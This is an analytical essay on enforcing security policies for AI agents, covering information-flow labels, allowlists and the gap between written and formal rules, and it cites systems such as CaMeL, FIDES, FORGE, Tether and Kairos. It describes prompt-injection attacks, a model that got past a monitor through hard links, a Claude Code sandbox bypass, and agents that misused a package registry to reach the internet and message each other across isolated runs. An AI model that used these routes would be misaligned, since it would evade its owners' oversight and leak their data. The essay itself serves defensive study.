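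Rewriting a program can enforce some policies without predicting what the program would do. In the example of the secret file, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with what it would have done if the file didn't exist. Hamlen and colleagues instead change the program so that every directory listing it receives leaves the file out. This doesn't affect a program that would have ignored the file, and it prevents any other program from reacting to it, so nobody has to find out which kind of program it is. The office could do something similar without altering the language model, by removing confidential files from the assistant's listings and search results whenever the assistant is writing to a customer.

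## Can rules that remember past steps and track data catch more?

Suppose the office's monitor blocks emails that send confidential files to outsiders, and the assistant sends a customer a status note every week. On Monday the monitor rightly allows the note. On Tuesday the assistant copies figures from the confidential sales report into the note, and the monitor allows this too, because both files stay inside the company. Then the assistant emails the note again. The file name and recipient are the same as on Monday, so a monitor that judges each action separately allows it again, and the figures reach the customer.

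*Tether* starts with an equivalent case, in which an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the file with a sensitive inventory, and uploads it again with the same command. A rule that checks each command on its own cannot allow the first upload and refuse the second.

The two-state automaton described earlier records only whether the assistant has read anything confidential. If copying counted as reading, it would stop the second email, but it would also stop every other outside email that day. Information-flow control instead keeps a record for each piece of data.

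### Labels that follow the data

The method has three steps:

1. Every source of data gets a label. The office might use two scales, one for confidentiality (public or confidential) and one for integrity (trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written the data).
2. Anything made from several pieces of data gets the strictest label among them on each scale. A document that combines a public price list with a confidential forecast is confidential, and one that draws on a stranger's email is untrusted.
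3. Before data leaves, or determines an action that matters, the monitor compares the label with what the destination or action permits.

In symbols, if a result is made from x₁ to xₙ, then

label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ),

where ⊔, called the join, picks the least strict label that is at least as strict as each input's. If a label is a list of sources, the join is simply the union of the lists. Dorothy Denning published this model in 1976, long before anyone applied it to language models.

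In the office example, the method starts by treating the assistant's context (all the text in the model's current input) as public and trusted. The only rule is that confidential data may go to colleagues but not to outsiders.

| Action | Label of the context afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the confidential sales report | Confidential, trusted | Allow |
| 2. Save a summary of it in a new file | Unchanged, and the file gets the same label | Allow |
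| 3. Email the summary to a colleague | Unchanged | Allow |
| 4. Read a customer's email | Confidential, untrusted | Allow |
| 5. Email the summary to the customer | Unchanged | Refuse |
| 6. Email the opening hours to the customer | Unchanged | Refuse |

The monitor blocks the fifth action without having to recognise any sales figures. The summary's label depends on where its contents came from, so rounding, translating or paraphrasing the figures doesn't change the label. This is an advance on Sentinel, which searched outgoing mail for exact amounts.

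The sixth refusal is a false positive, caused by how the second step has to work when a language model combines the data. People can inspect an ordinary program's code and establish that its output depends on only two of the files it opened. A language model computes each word from everything in its context, and *Kairos* describes tracking individual values through that computation as an open problem. Asking the model which inputs it used would not help, because the guarantee is supposed to hold even if the model is hostile. Looking for copied text is not enough either, since the assistant that proposed Friday or Monday depending on whether the company had been sold copied nothing from the confidential file. The only safe assumption is that every output depends on every input, so every output must carry the join of all the inputs' labels.

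### Label spread and exceptions

Under this rule, labels only get stricter as work goes on. Once the assistant has read one customer's email, everything it writes for the rest of the session is untrusted. Any notes it saves are untrusted too, and so is any later session that opens them. In an office where most tasks begin with incoming mail, the untrusted label will soon cover nearly everything. *Kairos* likewise predicts that if every effect inherited the labels of all the data read so far, its monitor could approve almost nothing by itself after the first untrusted read.

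The owners need authorised exceptions to get work done. Declassification lowers a confidentiality label, as when a manager approves a summary for release. Endorsement accepts untrusted data as trusted, as when the owners decide that a known supplier's form may set a delivery date.

An exception permits something that the labels alone would have stopped, so the guarantee then depends on whoever or whatever grants the exception. If the manager overlooks one sales figure when approving the summary, the monitor will let it go to the customer. This follows the written policy, which allows release with the manager's approval, but it is a miss because it violates the intended constraint.

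Recent systems try to keep the labels from covering everything, and they differ in where they place the exceptions.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Two designs from 2025 control what enters the model's context. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, uses two models. One sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted data but has no tools, so it can only return values. An interpreter runs the program, keeps a label on each value and checks the policy before each tool call. An instruction planted in an email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email.

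The email can still change the values that the plan uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the minutes to the address in Anna's latest message, and an outsider sends a message that looks like Anna's. The plan stays the same, but the minutes go to the outsider. The policy can block any recipient address taken from an untrusted source, but then the request needs an exception when the message really is from Anna.

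A plan written in advance also suits only tasks whose steps are known in advance, so *Kairos* left CaMeL out of its test on open-ended tasks. It did test CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 0.2%, but it also reduced the share of attack-free tasks the agent completed from 82.7% to 38.0%. With Llama 3.3, which completed few tasks even without a defence, that share fell only from 29.8% to 26.5%. These figures come from single runs by a competing team, so they are weak evidence of how well CaMeL could perform if its own developers ran it.

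FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan step by step as usual. It can store a tool's result in a variable without showing the contents to the planning model, so the context keeps its label until the model needs to see the text. Under the policy's two rules, the agent may not take consequential actions once its context contains untrusted content, or send confidential data to a destination that isn't cleared for it. The first rule is so strict that after reading one stranger's email, the agent can't share a folder even if the user explicitly asked it to.

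Both designs take over part of the agent program and protect only known tools. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the labels don't follow the data inside the script, which fits FIDES's weak results on scripted violations in the ActPlane test.

### Tracing each argument

FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. When a model writes a message, FORGE draws an arrow to it from every message in the history that the model received, so the conservative assumption about models applies here too. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that may have contributed to it.

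The Datalog rules can follow a chain of dependencies of any length because their definitions refer to themselves. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries a secret. A third rule blocks any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries a secret. In a small test, a document contained instructions to send top-secret data to an outside address. The agent obeyed in all five trials when only its prompt forbade this, and in none of the five when the rules were active.

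Because this rule blocks an action only when both conditions hold, it would allow the office assistant to send the sales report to a customer by mistake if no untrusted text was in its context. The rule targets prompt injection. Owners who want to prevent every leak would have to stop the assistant from sending any secret, whether or not its context contains untrusted text.

The graph can also show what is missing from an action's history. In a test of a five-agent system that looks up drug labels, the rule required a supervisor's approval somewhere in the history of each request. The agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs without enforcement and none in 15 runs with it. All 15 enforced runs still ended with the correct answer.

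FORGE's developers then compared two policies on AgentDojo. The first was FIDES's two rules. The second, called the provenance policy, checks where each argument of an action came from instead of checking only the label of the whole context. It can allow an agent to send an email from an untrusted context if the user named the recipient or the recipient is in a trusted record. For consequential actions such as deletions, it also checks that the user asked for that kind of effect and, in most cases, for that particular target.

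The agent was GPT-4o, and each configuration went through five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all four rows below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
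| FIDES's two rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last column leaves out attacks in which the monitor blocked every step. AgentDojo's scoring counts some of these as successes, which gives attack success rates of 0.6% for FIDES's rules and 0.9% for the provenance policy. Without the reminder, the agent completed 57.3% of the harmless tasks and 49.4% of the attacked ones under the provenance policy, compared with 32.2% and 31.0% under FIDES's rules.

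The results show that judging each argument separately can let the agent do much of the work that label spread prevents. They don't measure FIDES itself, because the test applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, presumably without the variables that keep untrusted text out of the context. The agent got more work done with the simple list of permitted tools than with either policy, but more attacks got through.

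The provenance policy's results depend on carefully written exceptions, some of which were hard to write. A user who asks the agent to delete the largest file has authorised a deletion without naming the file, so the monitor works out from the file listing which one is largest. At first, the monitor accepted any listing, so after the agent deleted the right file, a new listing would have allowed it to delete the next largest. The developers added a rule that refuses the deletion if any listing in the history shows a different file as the largest. Details like this suggest that they wrote the policy with AgentDojo's tasks in mind, and it may block more work or miss more attacks on unfamiliar tasks.

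One exception did fail in three of 4,745 attacked runs without the reminder, when a planted instruction got the agent to book an expensive hotel. The monitor had correctly tracked where everything came from. The written policy allowed the booking because the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates, the hotel was in a trusted catalogue, and no rule checked the user's price limit.

Besides complete mediation, FORGE's guarantee requires what its developers call faithful observation, meaning that the graph must contain every event and influence the rules depend on. Extra arrows can only cause unnecessary refusals, but a missing arrow can hide a leak. This could happen if one operation starts several tasks at once and the monitor has to decide before their messages are recorded.

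### Following files outside the conversation

*Tether* limits label spread by keeping separate labels for the agent's context and for each file. It first runs every command in a temporary layer over the file system, holds outgoing requests at a proxy, and records the system calls. It then uses these to infer a sequence of simple actions, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows these actions, the monitor makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests; otherwise, it discards both.

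Let T be the label of the context and σ(f) the label of file f. The main actions change the labels as follows.

| Inferred action | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Read f into the conversation | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| Write to f from the conversation | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| Copy f to g | σ(g) becomes σ(f), joined with a label for g's folder |
| Upload f | No change, but the policy checks σ(f) first |

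Copying a file does not change T, because the contents never enter the conversation. The office assistant could move the sales report to an archive and still write to customers afterwards. In the status note example, copying would give the note the report's label, so the monitor would allow Monday's email and refuse the second one. Copying the figures through any number of intermediate files would not change this, since each copy keeps the label.

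Programs pose the same problem as models because the monitor can record which files a program opened but not what it did with their contents. *Tether* therefore assumes that everything a program has read may influence everything it writes afterwards. A command that searches the whole disk for a word opens every file, including the secret ones, so it counts as having read them all.

The developers replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of programming and system administration work. *Tether* blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Only 17 of those 74 were stopped because of reads of sensitive files, such as the disk search, so label spread stopped few harmless runs here. But the test included only runs in which the system could trace and model every action, and the developers had refined the policy on runs from the same benchmarks. The perfect score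 therefore doesn't predict how well the system would block new kinds of attack.

The rules also depend on inferring the right actions from the system calls. When the developers had another model try to get past the first version of the monitor in ten tasks, 40% of the attempts succeeded. One cause was that the software overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attempt succeeded.

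### Deciding at the last moment

*Kairos* puts its monitor at the edge of a virtual machine and, like an edit automaton, can hold an effect back while the agent continues. Under its policy, the monitor refuses any effect that an explicit rule forbids. It releases any other effect immediately if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source and the destination is cleared for any sensitive data in the effect. If either condition fails, the monitor holds the effect.

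The monitor finds out where a value came from by comparing it with what the agent has received, ignoring capital letters and spaces. This avoids label spread almost entirely, so the agent can read a stranger's email and still write to an address that the user typed. If the monitor fails to recognise a trusted address, it holds the email for something else to decide, but if it fails to recognise sensitive data, it releases the email.

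A reworded summary of the sales report, sent to a customer the user named, would therefore appear to contain nothing sensitive. The developers' claims about such decisions do not cover agents that deliberately disguise data. That exclusion is larger than it looks, because summarising changes the words even when nobody intends to hide anything.

The developers use the term confinement for the guarantee that nothing takes effect before the monitor releases it. This guarantee doesn't depend on this matching. It holds even for a fully hostile agent, as long as the virtual machine and the monitor work and the agent has no other way out.

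The held effects are settled at commit, when they would become permanent. By default, a separate language model without tools decides based on the user's request, where the values came from and what the agent has done in the meantime. It can release effects the policy left undecided, but not those the policy refused. In the harmless AgentDojo runs, the policy released 83% of the effects by itself, and the model refused only one of the others.

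A model that reads untrusted text therefore decides the exceptions here, and an attacker can try to persuade it. On AutoDojo, a benchmark in which the attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the model mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

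Waiting also reduces how many tasks the agent completes, because later steps often need the result of an action the monitor is still holding. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in only 1.7% of cases with *Kairos*, but the agent completed 37.1% of the tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without it. All these benchmarks simulate their tools, so they tested the monitor's decisions but not the virtual machine that the confinement guarantee depends on.

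### What a refusal discloses

A refused action can still reveal information. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes how an agent that is denied access to a file may learn from the denial that the file exists. If an office opens a file on each employee under investigation, the file's existence is itself confidential. The agent can then mention the file in an email, and rules that track labelled data won't block the email, because the agent never read any such data. One refusal reveals little, but many together can show which resources an organisation protects.

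The leak follows from how monitors treat refused actions. *Tether*, for instance, formally proves that a refused action leaves every label unchanged. This is sensible, because otherwise an attacker could alter the labels with failed attempts. It also means that the agent's context keeps its old label after the agent learns something from the refusal.

Chinaei proposes to record each refusal in the graph of events and link it to the agent's next tool call. The monitor then refuses any call that can be traced back to a refusal through such a link. Nobody can tell what the model inferred from a refusal, so the link is a guess based on timing, and Chinaei accepts that this rule will block some harmless calls. In a purpose-built test, a prototype blocked all three attacks and a simpler monitor missed all three, but only one of the attacks involved a refusal. The test shows that the mechanism can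 work, but not how often such leaks occur or how much ordinary work it would obstruct.

The published algorithm seems both too broad and too narrow. Taken literally, it would refuse the call after every refusal, so a single mistake could end the session. A practical version would presumably apply only to actions that send data out. The algorithm also links a refusal only to the next call and what follows from its result, although the refusal stays in the model's context much longer. Treating the refusal message as data, with the label of whatever the agent asked for, would be more consistent with the rest of information-flow control, and would also spread the labels further.

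The owners could instead make refusals less informative, for example by giving the same answer for a protected file as for one that doesn't exist. But agents work better when they are told what went wrong. In FORGE's test with drug labels, the refusals came with an explanation of how to get the missing approval, and the agents recovered from all 40. In the ActPlane test, agents rarely complied with a rule after a refusal with no explanation.

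### The misses that remain

Labels close the gap that let the status note through. If the labels are correct at the source, every step passes them on, and the monitor checks them at every exit, an attacker can no longer evade the rules by splitting a leak into harmless-looking steps or rewording the data. FIDES's rules and *Tether* come closest to this protection. The provenance policy and *Kairos* give up part of it to let agents do more work.

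Some harm does not pass through a labelled exit. With the reminder on, ten of 4,745 attacks took effect under the provenance policy, and in all ten the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer to the user. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does not treat that answer as an action to be checked. Checking it for secrets would not have stopped these attacks, because the recommendation contained none and went to the user who had asked for it.

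In other cases the data goes only where it is allowed to go, but its content is harmful. A programming agent that is allowed to edit a file can put a deliberate flaw in it, and the flow from agent to file is the same as for an honest edit. Among runs outside its main test, *Tether* classifies 28.2% from one benchmark and 22.1% from the other as ones that only a person or model that understands the content could assess.

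A mistake in labeling data also carries over to anything derived from that data. If nobody marks the sales report as confidential, the monitor will treat the report and every copy and summary of it as public, and will let the assistant send them to anyone.

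## Can rules cover kinds of action nobody foresaw?

Labels protect the sales report only against the kinds of sharing that the office's rules mention. The owners' first rule refused email to outsiders and allowed everything else, so it let through the folder link, which nobody had thought of. They could instead have allowed the assistant to read files and email colleagues, and had the monitor refuse everything else. Then, even if the owners had forgotten about folder links, the monitor would have refused the link because no rule allowed sharing a folder.

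The first rule is a denylist, which names the actions to refuse. The second is an allowlist, which names the actions to permit and refuses all others (default deny). An action nobody foresaw can become a missed attack under a denylist, but under an allowlist it should become at worst an unnecessary refusal. For example, if the outside auditors can't open their folder, they complain and the owners add an entry for them.

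However, the monitor compares its list with descriptions of actions, not with the actions themselves. Let event(a) be the description that the monitor receives of action a, and let L be the set of descriptions that the allowlist permits. The monitor refuses a exactly when

event(a) ∉ L.

The rules therefore catch an unforeseen action only if the monitor classifies it as unknown. If its description matches an entry that someone wrote with a different action in mind, the monitor allows it. For example, if the office's allowlist includes running short programs, the monitor allows both a script that tidies a spreadsheet and one that sends out the sales report.

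The software also has to apply the default correctly. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Claude Code's network sandbox allowed all outgoing traffic when users set it to block everything, until Anthropic fixed the error in November 2025.

### The trouble with listing threats

Antivirus software is the best-known example of a denylist. In its classic form, researchers catch a virus and add a stretch of its code, called a signature, to a list. The scanner blocks every program that contains a listed signature, so a new virus gets through until somebody has caught and analysed it.

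Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no scanner can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. He defined a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a procedure D could always decide correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". Either result would be wrong, so D cannot exist.

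Judging programs by their behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself even meets Cohen's definition of a virus. Cohen also observed that no scanner can detect every virus, although each virus can be detected by some scanner.

Cohen's proof doesn't rule out a scanner that is usually right. Evans (2017) argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the sensible aim is a method that works well in practice, even if nothing can work in theory. The proof also doesn't rule out an allowlist, which only has to check whether somebody has approved a program, not whether the program is a virus.

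In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005) makes a practical case against compiling denylists, which he calls "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate applications on his computer. Allowing only those 30 would take far less work and would also stop viruses that nobody had seen yet. When a client with a banking website wanted to filter out known attacks, Ranum persuaded them to accept only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site held up well, but this is anecdotal evidence from a single site.

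Ranum expected managers to object that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list everything they needed. He answered that a chief technology officer ought to know what the company's technology is doing. That is reasonable for a list of programs, which change slowly. But the comparison of 30 with 75,000 also depends on how much each entry covers. A web browser counts as one application, but a person can use it to read the news, move money or publish a document.

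Denylists are still useful as an extra layer. Chinaei's monitor refuses any tool call whose arguments match the known formats of passwords and access keys. This check is easy to run and will catch many careless leaks, but it doesn't cover a format that nobody has added. The contracts of David and colleagues also combine allowlists and denylists.

Another approach is to describe how a program should behave instead of listing attacks. Ko (1995), in *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, did this for programs that run with special permissions on behalf of ordinary users. Earlier detectors could recognise an attack on such a program only if someone already knew the flaw it exploited, and these flaws were often subtle. Ko instead specified how each program should behave, based on its function and the system's security policy, and a monitor reported any departure from the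 specification. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt published a fuller account in 1997.

Ko's prototype detected several known attacks at once. Its specifications were therefore strict enough to exclude those attacks, but a test on known attacks can't show how many unknown ones the specifications would exclude. The prototype also worked from audit trails, which record what a program has done, so it detected intrusions instead of preventing them. The method suits a program with one narrow job, such as changing a user's password, because someone can write down everything the program needs to do.

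### Why an agent's actions are hard to list

A phone app also has a fairly fixed job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Android's developers provide a set of permissions, the app's developer selects the ones the app needs, and the user approves them at installation. A torch app that asks for the user's contacts looks suspicious because it has no use for them.

An agent has no such developer deciding in advance what the task requires. The user describes a task in ordinary language, often incompletely, and the agent works out the steps as it goes. It may combine tools in ways nobody planned, follow links to any website, and continue for any number of steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls the agent's action space open. In one morning, the office assistant might legitimately need the contacts, the calendar, the sales figures and a website its owners have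 never heard of.

An allowlist is still possible, because the assistant has a finite number of tools, but nobody can list in advance everything it might do with them. The owners have to choose between broad entries, such as "run a program", and narrow entries that will keep turning out to be too few. Every complaint about a refusal is a reason to add an entry, so allowlists tend to grow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions is safer than widening it, because every earlier prohibition stays in place if the enforcement doesn't change.

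### Approved tools with unforeseen effects

General-purpose tools are the hardest to control with an allowlist, because approving a shell, an interpreter or a browser also approves whatever the agent can do through it. Cohen noticed a similar problem with interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Even if nobody can alter the interpreter itself, people can still write a virus in any language it runs, if the language is general enough.

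A tool approved for one purpose can give agents much wider access. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents had access to a shared package registry, which engineers had approved for downloading software components. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the agents used it to make arbitrary requests to the internet. They also used its shared storage to exchange messages between runs that were supposed to be isolated.

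The network diagnostic that could carry secrets out of Claude Code was also more general than it seemed. It is usually used to test a connection, but any command that contacts another machine sends it data, and whoever chooses the command's arguments partly determines what that data is.

OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the entry for this flaw in a public vulnerability database, attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates it as high severity. Anthropic released a fix, which users with automatic updates received automatically, and forced the remaining old versions to update. Correcting the list closes this route but doesn't establish that all the other commands on it are safe.

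Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied such side effects more systematically in *Agent Approval Laundering*. In one case, a programming agent got approval for a command that installs a project's software packages. The approval record accurately described the command as starting a program, but didn't mention that installing the packages also ran another script and wrote a file. In another case, an approved call to a documentation tool also connected to the network.

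The researchers sorted effects into six broad classes, such as starting a process, changing a file or using the network. They compared the classes in each approval record with those that occurred, and checked whether information available before approval could have filled any gaps in the record. The 11 runs on public projects in the table are part of the 111.

| Information used | Cases with an omitted effect (of 111) | Runs on public projects with an omitted effect (of 11) |
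|---|---|---|
| The approval record alone | 40 | 10 |
| Also what such commands generally do | 17 | 2 |
| Also the project's own configuration files | 13 | 0 |

The researchers chose projects that contained the mechanisms they wanted to study, so these figures don't estimate how often approvals are incomplete in everyday use. The figures do show that much of the missing information existed beforehand. For the documentation tool, a 123-byte configuration file would have revealed the network connection. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two runs have identical records but call for different decisions, no rule based on the record alone can be right about both. The office's monitor couldn't distinguish Monday's email to the mailing list from Tuesday's for the same reason.

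Tools can also change after somebody approves them. If the office's file store adds a button that publishes a folder as a website, an entry that allows "use the file store" now covers publishing. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, note that agent tools differ from an operating system's own calls in this way because an agent may discover new tools or receive updated ones while it is running.

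Other dangers come from combining tools that are acceptable separately. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise against giving one agent all three of the following: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. A list of individually approved tools has no entry for this combination, and each of the three looks reasonable when the owners add it.

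### Narrow tools

The most direct remedy is to make each entry cover less. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that every tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level, and that an agent receive only the tools its current task needs. Sensitive tools should also offer a preview and a way to undo the action. Sharma and Shah would add limits on each parameter's range and on how long a permission lasts. If the office replaced its script tool with one that could only sort and total spreadsheet columns, an attacker would have no network connection to misuse.

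Cohen described the extreme version of this, a system that can only display a file and so can't modify one. He thought such restrictions might be practical for fixed database and mail systems, "but certainly not in a development environment." The same division probably holds for agents. A customer-service agent can do most of its work with a few narrow tools, but a programming agent has to run code that doesn't exist when the rules are written.

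Declarations can also be missing or wrong. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's developer may annotate a tool as read-only or non-destructive, and the application that runs the agent decides whether to ask a person before a call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source agent applications and development kits and found that 32 have no approval step by default. It then paired a sample of destructive tools, such as those that delete data, with the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, no person had to approve the call.

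If the applications asked the user about every tool that lacked a reassuring annotation, that share would fall to 5.4%. This is a mild form of default deny that asks the user instead of refusing. It works because most destructive tools in the sample aren't annotated as safe. The remaining 5.4% are presumably destructive tools annotated as harmless, so the application wouldn't treat them as unknown, and an attacker who wrote a tool would annotate it the same way.

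### Limits on effects

The owners can also restrict effects, whichever tool causes them. A rule that allows connections only to listed destinations would apply to the network diagnostic, an installation script and a tool not yet invented. Data can leave a machine in far fewer ways than there are commands that might send it, so a list of effects is easier to complete than a list of safe commands.

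Such a rule covers only the effects it describes. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) evaluates a check of this kind against tool calls injected by an attacker. The check extracts the domains and package names from a command and allows the command only if all of them are on a list. It is deterministic and adds almost no delay, but it can stop only attacks that involve an unlisted domain or package. It would miss a command that deletes the user's files, because that command contains no domain or package name.

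The same evaluation includes a language model that reviews the full effect of each command. The first stage of the review errs strongly towards blocking. The second stage considers exceptions, and the user confirms any decision to override a block. This review can cover kinds of harm that nobody listed, but whether it does in a given case depends on the model's judgment.

Zhang and colleagues' software reads a project's configuration files, predicts which classes of effect a command will have, and attaches the prediction to the approval request before anyone decides. On 17 workflows set aside for testing, it predicted the exact set of effects in 13, compared with 9 for predictions based on the command alone. The number of effects missing from the approval records fell from 10 to 3.

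Each of the three unannounced effects is a possible missed attack. If the operating system refused every effect outside the prediction, it would block all three. But the classes are very broad. An approval for "network" doesn't specify which server the command may contact or what it may send, so the owners would still need a rule about destinations. The attack on Claude Cowork also showed that an approved destination can have more than one use.

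### Approval that expires when a tool changes

Chinaei's monitor deals with changing tools by recording a hash of each tool's input schema the first time the agent uses the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that is practically certain to change if the text does. If the schema later changes, the monitor treats the tool as unknown again and refuses the call, as default deny requires.

The fingerprint covers the schema but not the program behind it. A file store could begin publishing every folder it receives without changing the arguments it accepts. The owners could fingerprint the program itself if it runs on their own machine, but not if it runs as a service on someone else's machine. Trusting the schema at first use also gives no protection against a tool that was malicious from the start.

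Sharma and Shah propose an admission step that classifies every new tool, assigns its permissions and sets its audit rules before an agent may use it. The system would refuse any tool whose classification is incomplete. This is sound in principle, but their position paper reports no experiments, and the system will treat a misclassified tool as a familiar kind. If tools change often and every small change needs a new approval, the people responsible may also stop reading what they approve.

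### Current guidance

Rittenhouse and Johnson describe default deny at the tool call as the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. They recommend a policy engine that evaluates each call by what it affects and what would happen if it went wrong, and they want a person to approve high-impact actions however confident the system is. Amazon, Rittenhouse's employer, makes Cedar, one of the two engines they name, so it has an interest in the advice. Help Net Security describes default deny as the defence that still works when the others fail. That is true when a model misbehaves or a prompt is poisoned, but not when a permitted call has an effect nobody foresaw.

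Government advice is more cautious. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint advice on AI agents. According to the summary in *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk tasks. These restrictions limit the damage from actions nobody foresaw.

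The office assistant reads confidential files, opens mail from strangers and writes to outsiders, which are the three capabilities that Rittenhouse and Johnson want to keep apart. The owners could replace it with two assistants that share no files or messages. One would work with confidential documents and communicate only with colleagues, and the other would answer customers but have no access to those documents. If an attacker found a new way to get data out through the second assistant, that assistant would have no sales report to send, but it also couldn't answer a customer whose question depends on one.

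## Do the written rules say what their authors meant?

Even with the assistant split in two, the owners still have to decide which documents one assistant may open and which people the other may write to. They want to keep confidential documents from reaching outsiders, but a monitor can't check that until somebody replaces "confidential" and "outsider" with things a program can look up.

The first term is harder to define than it looks. If the owners treat everyone in the company directory as an insider, they may include a contractor who works for a competitor two days a week, and they will leave out the auditors, who need to see the accounts. The second term is harder still, because a list of customers and a list of discounts may each be harmless but together reveal what every customer pays.

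Somebody also has to label the documents. If authors label their own, some will forget. If every document starts out confidential, staff will remove many labels to get their work done. If a language model assigns the labels, the model becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Whatever the owners choose, the formal rule will look something like this: refuse to send document d to recipient r if

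label(d) = confidential and r ∉ directory.

The monitor can apply this rule exactly, but the rule replaces two judgments with two lookups. Where a lookup differs from the judgment it replaces, the monitor can miss an attack or refuse an action needlessly.

### What instruction files leave unsaid

Before building ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues studied how much real instructions leave unspecified. In May 2026 they collected 84 instruction files for coding agents from 64 popular software projects and divided them into 2,116 statements. They classed 1,361 of these as policies because they required, forbade or set conditions on an action by the agent. The rest described the project.

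Seventeen percent of the policies concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain the reasoning before making changes. The other 83%, or 1,127 policies, concerned things a computer system can observe: the contents of files, a single event, or the order of several events and the movement of data between them. But most of these did not specify exactly which files or commands they applied to.

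| What a rule needs besides the text | Share of the 1,127 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.4% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Facts about the project | 64.2% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |
| Facts about the current task | 9.4% | "Do not update dependencies without approval." |

Only about 300 of the 1,361 policies, or 22%, could therefore be turned into enforceable rules using their text alone. Policies about sequences and data flow were the least complete, with 95% needing further context.

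Missing facts about a project are easier to deal with than approvals given during a task. Someone can find out once which command runs the full test suite, and the rule then holds until the project changes. But approval for an update may come in the middle of a conversation, so nobody can write it into a rule beforehand. ActPlane lets the agent write the concrete rules because the agent is already reading both the project and the task. Zheng and colleagues regard such rules as help for a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes, not as protection against a hostile one.

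Language models did most of the classification. A pipeline extracted the statements in two passes and labelled each one by type, topic, method of enforcement and context needed. A script confirmed that the extracts covered the files completely and matched them word for word, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators then reviewed 100 statements sampled across the categories and confirmed the labels.

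This should have caught obvious errors, but whether a policy is complete without context is partly a matter of opinion, and reviewers who see a proposed label first tend to accept it. Many of the policies are also coding conventions unrelated to security. Hong and colleagues' higher figure of 74% came from agents with narrow jobs, where most terms in the rules probably already matched a field in some record.

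### When a text and a formal policy agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers a criterion for a correct translation. Let N be the text in ordinary language and P the formal policy. They agree if, for every state s that the system can reach and every action a,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s.

The monitor will miss anything that P permits but N forbids, and it will block acceptable work that N permits but P forbids. The paper calls agreement in both directions mutual entailment and describes three obstacles to it.

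The text and the policy first need a common vocabulary, which the paper calls grounding. Somebody has to list the actions available to the agent and define terms such as "sensitive" or "trusted site". The office's directory and document labels are an attempt at this. Until they exist, there is no definite answer to whether the text and the policy agree about a particular email.

Checking the agreement is also difficult because, even with a fixed vocabulary, a person or a language model has to interpret the text and may get it wrong. The paper asks whether rule authors could write their requirements in a restricted form that makes this check reliable enough to be worth combining with deterministic enforcement. A form with separate fields for the document, the recipient and the exceptions would leave less to interpret than a paragraph in a staff handbook.

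The last obstacle is translating the text into a policy. A translator that can't guarantee full agreement should at least limit how far the policy can differ from the text. It should also be able to revise the policy as the task develops. According to the paper, existing systems usually leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result, so the policy isn't guaranteed to be correct.

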